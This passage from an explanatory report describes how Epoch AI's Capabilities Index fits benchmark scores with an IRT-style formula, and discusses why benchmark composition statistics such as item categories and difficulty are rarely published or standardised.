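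expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the IRT formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability. Scores tend to rise quickly if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and slowly if they range from easy to very hard.

The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Few people would run a 2026 model on WinoGrande, an easy commonsense test from 2019, or a 2019 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third. For example, if one model has scores on WinoGrande and MMLU, and another has scores on GPQA and FrontierMath, a model with scores on MMLU and GPQA connects them. Long chains of this kind are fragile, so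 Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results.

Software then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. As in the one-parameter model, the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would give the same predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

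Using total scores lets the index include benchmarks that don't publish results for each item, but it also means that a benchmark split into two halves and entered as two benchmarks would count about twice as much. The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing alone gives 25% on a four-option test, and faulty items can make 100% unattainable.

### Predicting a score on an untested benchmark

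Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Suppose a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and hasn't taken WeirdML. The prediction takes three steps:

1. Convert the score to log-odds: ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94.
2. Divide by ARC-AGI's slope and add its difficulty: 0.94 / 0.21 + 145.4 = 149.9. This is the model's estimated capability.
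3. Put that capability into WeirdML's formula: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (149.9 − 145.4))) = 59%.

The real index wouldn't estimate a capability from one result, since it requires at least four scores in a useful range.

Cross-validation estimates how accurate such predictions are by hiding some of the scores, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. In Ho and colleagues' data, the mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 points. Predicting the overall average every time would have been off by about 27 points. The index is therefore informative, but if it predicts 59%, the actual score is probably somewhere between 40% and 80%, which is too imprecise to explain a 5-point gap between two benchmarks.

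### How stable the scale is

Ho and colleagues recalculated the pace of progress 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. With all the benchmarks included, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. With some removed, the estimate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing which benchmark set the units also made little difference.

METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks that each model can complete provide an external check on the index. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those times, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

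Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies tune their models to popular benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from those they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but chance could easily produce this difference.

These checks don't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But that depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits just as well. The two shapes differ near the floor and ceiling, so they can give different distances between the same two models.

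Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for the newest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates difficulty in these cases.

### The index in late 2026

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) introduced a method that calculates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

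The new method can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities take the formula and the set of benchmarks as given, so they don't include the chance that a different set would rank the other model higher.

The set of benchmarks changes over time. Ho and colleagues used 38 in 2025, Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number as 41, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July 2026. Because the software fits all the results together, a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again, so it's best to compare index values from the same date.

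The new method can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so it changes them to 99.9% before the calculation. This cut-off has nothing to do with what the model can do, but it affects the results, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, a score of 99.9% by itself would put a model 86 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 57 points above. The model's other scores limit the effect.

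### Is one number enough?

The ADeLe Team objects that the index depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and both change every few months. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 keeps the numbers in a familiar range but doesn't remove this dependence. If Epoch AI added a dozen agent benchmarks, models that are good at agent tasks would probably rise relative to the others.

The ADeLe Team also points out that if every current model has an important ability, or none does, that ability creates no differences in their scores, so statistical analysis of those differences can't find it. This may be one reason why studies disagree about how many abilities language models have. The team cites one study that found three, another that found one, and Epoch AI's analysis, which found two.

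These are good reasons not to read the index as a fixed measure of intelligence. But the index predicts scores fairly well, so the team's other objection, that a single dimension explains and predicts little, is only partly right. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the index explains an average of 71% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 40, 81%. Epoch AI justifies the single scale by the high correlations between benchmarks.

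In ADeLe's own experiments, too, the full set of dimension ratings predicted results on new benchmarks only slightly better than a single rating of overall difficulty did. The separate ratings are more useful for explaining a result, since a single capability score can't show whether a model failed for lack of knowledge or lack of logic.

A single number does worse at comparing similar models. Much of its success comes from telling weak models from strong ones, which is easy when the data span several years. If two models are 2 points apart on the index, the one with the higher index should lead by at most 4 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope. If each prediction is typically off by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the model with the lower index would score higher about two times in five.

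Some of these errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A second number for each model could represent this difference.

Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, which favours agent tasks over vision and mathematics, is one such number. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and GPT-5 scores lowest. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores using models with similar results, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is. Still, the pattern agrees with the errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, so it probably isn't just noise.

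Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the first two keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate the models' capabilities from one subject's benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a real example of the choice of benchmarks changing the leader:

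| | General index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra's general score here is 3 points lower than in the November newsletter, which came out after the change of method. That difference is larger than its 2-point lead in the table. The software engineering index is a good starting point for choosing a model for programming, while the general index is better for following progress over several years.

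A high position on the index doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index. The index only compares models with each other and with benchmarks, so an employer needs a separate test with its own pass mark.

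Anthropic calculates its own version of the index and has included it in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, since Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to the ADeLe Team, the Mythos card discusses how the scale depends on the models and benchmarks used. An online note titled *Epoch AI* says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to the note, the results aren't directly comparable with the public index because too little data connects the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

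More models with results on both sets would strengthen that link, but outsiders can't run the internal benchmarks or recalculate the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, notes that Anthropic published the index values only as a plot, so the consultant had to read them off the image.

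## Why composition statistics are rarely standardised

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's internal index because the results behind it are private. Public benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Explaining a score gap requires each item's category, its difficulty rating and each model's result on it, and benchmarks seldom include all three.

### What authors report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of 46,114 articles found 2,189 candidates, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

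Of these benchmarks, 78.2% define what they measure. But 47.8% of those definitions are contested, because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. About 61% treat their subject as a combination of several abilities, so their overall score depends on the mix of abilities tested.

How authors choose items determines that mix. In 12.3% of cases, they used only datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, which means deliberately picking items from such a range. These teams must have had some plan for the composition, and publishing it would have taken little extra work.

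In 42.6% of the benchmarks, authors also reused some items from earlier benchmarks, along with whatever mix of subjects those had. (The paper's recommendations give 38.2% for benchmarks and human exams together, which can't be right if the figure for benchmarks alone is higher.) Only 16.0% of the benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most authors leave out error bars, which they could calculate from data they already have, so it's no surprise that they leave out composition statistics too.

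These percentages are approximate, because when two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. None of these figures shows how many benchmarks publish a category for each item.

*Evaluation Cards* checks 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 fields. The median benchmark has three of them filled in (10.7%). Actual documentation is probably better than that, because the fields about a benchmark's purpose and design come from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. The median benchmark probably has no card, so those fields are left empty even if a paper describes the benchmark well.

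Some details exist but get lost when people copy results. Batzner and colleagues describe what their software keeps from 15 public leaderboards and similar sources. Four of them show the range:

| Leaderboard | What it tests | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | Share of the 500 tasks solved |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Accuracy and standard error |
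| BFCL | Calling software tools | Overall accuracy and accuracy by type of task, such as multi-turn or web search |
| RewardBench, version 1 | Models that rate responses | Overall score and scores for subsets such as chat, safety and reasoning |

The share of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model solves doesn't show its success rate on the longer ones. None of the 15 descriptions mentions difficulty ratings for individual items. Difficulty appears only in the names of some subsets, such as "chat-hard" in RewardBench and "MATH Level 5", the hardest of MATH's five levels.

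### Disagreement about categories and difficulty

Composition statistics are rarely standardised partly because researchers don't agree on categories. BenchHub has 64 narrow subjects, RepBench has 182 categories and ADeLe has 18 scales. You can convert shares from one scheme to another only if the categories of one fit inside those of the other. If one scheme separates biology from medicine and another has only "life sciences", you can add the biology and medicine shares together. But if the second scheme has "natural sciences" and "applied sciences", a question about how vaccines work could belong to either, and someone has to label the questions again.

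This explains why statistics from different benchmarks don't match, but not why a benchmark would be published without any. MMLU-Pro's scores on its 14 subjects are useful even if no other benchmark uses the same list. If authors publish each item's label and their definitions, other people can merge, split or replace the categories.

Agreement is hard to reach even on simpler matters. In July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 comments on the format that Batzner and colleagues developed for sharing results, none of them resolved. Contributors disagreed, for example, about whether to write "unknown" or "custom" when an evaluation didn't use standard software. A shared list of subjects would probably be much harder to agree on.

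Difficulty ratings have the additional problem that they depend on who took the test. They are still worth publishing, provided each comes with a description of the test takers and a date. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite with a statistical method that also estimates the difficulty of each item. Anyone with the results for each item can repeat such an analysis with newer models, so those results are more useful in the long run than a difficulty rating.

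Batzner and colleagues did something similar with GPQA Diamond, JudgeBench and a set of Wordle puzzles. The puzzles were generally harder than the other items and varied more in difficulty. The comparison is reliable only if enough of the same models were tested on all three.

### Hidden questions

Some benchmark owners keep their questions secret so that models can't train on them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends private questions or answers for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

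Benchmark owners can publish the composition while keeping the questions secret. They could release a table with one row per item, giving an arbitrary ID number, the subject, the difficulty, the answer format and whether each model got it right. That is enough to calculate composition effects and error bars. For multiple-choice questions, they would have to leave out the models' answers, because any answer marked as right would reveal the correct option.

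Outsiders still couldn't check the labels or look for faulty questions. An independent reviewer could do this in confidence for a random sample.

Two benchmark owners can compare hashes to search for shared questions without showing each other the questions. A hash is a code that software calculates from an item's question and reference answer, and the format from Batzner and colleagues has a field for it. Only identical items get identical codes, so this method finds only exact copies.

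Secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying some composition statistics, but it doesn't explain why the statistics are missing or why many public benchmarks also lack them.

### Missing results for single items

The people who build a benchmark can calculate the share of each category from the questions alone. Calculating a model's accuracy in each category also requires its result on every item, which only the people who ran the model have. Someone who wants to explain a score gap needs both groups to publish their part.

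Most published results don't include this detail. About 71% of the results in Batzner and colleagues' collection come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often report only total scores. You can't work out category scores from a total. If a model gets 75% on 1,000 items, its accuracy in a category of 200 items could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the evaluator has deleted the responses, someone has to run the model again, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

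This is the most serious obstacle, because later work can't always overcome it. Anyone can label a public benchmark years after its release. *Science* and other journals can't print thousands of answers in a table, but researchers can put them online, as Desai and colleagues did for 53 models. OpenEval, a repository designed for such data, has one entry per item, containing the item's text, the models' responses and statistics.

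### Cost and credit

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their collection would cost between $4,140 and $368,000, or between 2 cents and $1.60 each. The estimate, which they call conservative, assumes 1,000 items per benchmark and answers of only 20 tokens. At the prices in the higher estimate, a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per item would cost $125 for 1,000 items. Agents can cost more. A full run of CocoaBench, which tests agents on a variety of digital tasks, cost between $111 and $342.

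Labelling is much cheaper. At the same prices ($5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written), a model could label 1,000 items by subject for about $3, if each request has 500 tokens and each answer has 20. Checking about 200 of the labels by hand, at a minute each, would take less than four hours. Rating the items on all 18 of ADeLe's scales would cost about $190 if each request had 2,000 tokens. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for missing subject labels, though it is a good one for missing reruns, especially with agents.

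Academic credit may matter more than money. Researchers can publish a new benchmark, but rarely a careful description of an old one. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. They offer co-authorship for substantial contributions. *Evaluation Cards* adds that researchers have never widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, and that such forms duplicate work.

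These observations fit the explanation but don't prove it. A conference could test it by requiring a one-page composition table for every new benchmark. If nearly all authors supplied one, neither cost nor disagreement about categories could have been the main obstacle.

### Standards for datasets and benchmarks

Several standards already cover parts of what is needed. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's creators. One group covers the dataset's composition, including how many items of each type it contains. The creators answer in prose, which is useful to readers but hard for software to compare.

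Croissant, a machine-readable format from 2024, describes a dataset's files and the columns in them, so software can detect that a benchmark has a column called "subject". But Croissant doesn't require such a column or set a list of subjects.

Benchmark cards describe a benchmark as a whole. The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to state on the card the benchmark's goals, the concept it measures, its scoring rubric, its intended uses and its limitations. BetterBench, a quality checklist, has recommendations for every stage of a benchmark's life. In another checklist, Bean and colleagues tell authors to measure the parts of a concept separately, choose representative items and document any reused data. Authors could follow all of this advice without publishing a category for each item.

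Governments have also started to write guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Guidance from NAAIMES, published in July, builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to document each benchmark's subject matter, intended difficulty, item format and grading, and to read the items where possible. It also advises them to consider whether the benchmark covers the relevant tasks and has a suitable range of difficulty.

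This advice covers most of what someone comparing two benchmarks would want to know. But evaluators describe these features in their own words, so two descriptions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. "Intended difficulty" is also an author's rating, which is the least reliable kind.

Another NIST project may lead to more uniform records. The agency has drafted templates for documenting AI datasets and models, and took comments on them until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Since a benchmark contains a dataset, such a template could include the benchmark's composition.

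### Every Eval Ever

The most ambitious standard so far is Every Eval Ever, the format and collection from Batzner and colleagues. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the design. Each record describes one evaluation run in up to five blocks:

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the model's developer, and where the result comes from |
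| Model | The model's name and the provider or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and length limits |
| Results | Scores, what they measure, whether higher is better, and uncertainty |
| Items (optional) | Each question, reference answer, response and score |

Converters translate the output of three popular harnesses (HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI) into this format, and others read leaderboards. Another program checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of data. Contributors can leave out details they don't know, so the collection can include old and incomplete results. Nobody edits a record's data after it enters the collection, so contributors correct a mistake by adding a new record linked to the old one. If two harnesses give different scores, as with LLaMA 65B on MMLU, the collection keeps both.

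In May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 reporting formats. The model and benchmark counts are probably too high. For example, the list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and one for "Human". *Evaluation Cards* merges different spellings and counts 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, though it uses only about half as many results.

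The file for single items has no dedicated field for subject or difficulty. Contributors can put both in an optional "metadata" field, which accepts any labels. One team could write "subject: physics" and another "topic: mechanics", and both files would pass the automatic check. A difficulty of 3 could be an author's rating, a time band or an ADeLe level. Someone would have to work out what the labels mean before a program could combine them.

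Scores for whole categories have a similar problem. Global MMLU Lite has a score for each language and an average over all languages, and one reviewer of the format pointed out that nothing distinguishes the two. A program that averages every score in the record would count each language twice, once by itself and once in the average.

*Evaluation Cards* solves this by giving each score a place in a hierarchy, in which algebra, for example, is a "split" of the MATH benchmark. If each split also listed its number of items, anyone could calculate the benchmark's composition. Every Eval Ever has a field for the number of items behind a score, but on average across the 31 formats, only 30% of results include it.

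The rules for adding fields may have helped keep composition statistics out of the format. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if someone already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. These rules keep the format practical, but they make it harder to add statistics that are useful but rarely published.

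Contributors could record the missing information in the existing metadata field once they agreed on names and permitted values, so a composition standard wouldn't need a new file format. In the table below, "yes" means that Every Eval Ever has a dedicated field, even if few contributors fill it in.

| What a composition record needs | Already standardised? |
|---|---|
| Item number and hash | Yes |
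| Question, answer options and reference answer | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Yes |
| Each model's response and score on the item | Yes |
| Number of items behind each score | Yes |
| Which benchmark a category score belongs to | Only in *Evaluation Cards* |
| Subject and skill, with definitions | No |
| Rule for counting items with several labels | No |
| Who or what assigned the labels, and the error rate | No |
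| Difficulty, with its unit, test takers and date | No |
| Level of each ability the item demands | No |
| Original source of a reused or translated item | No |
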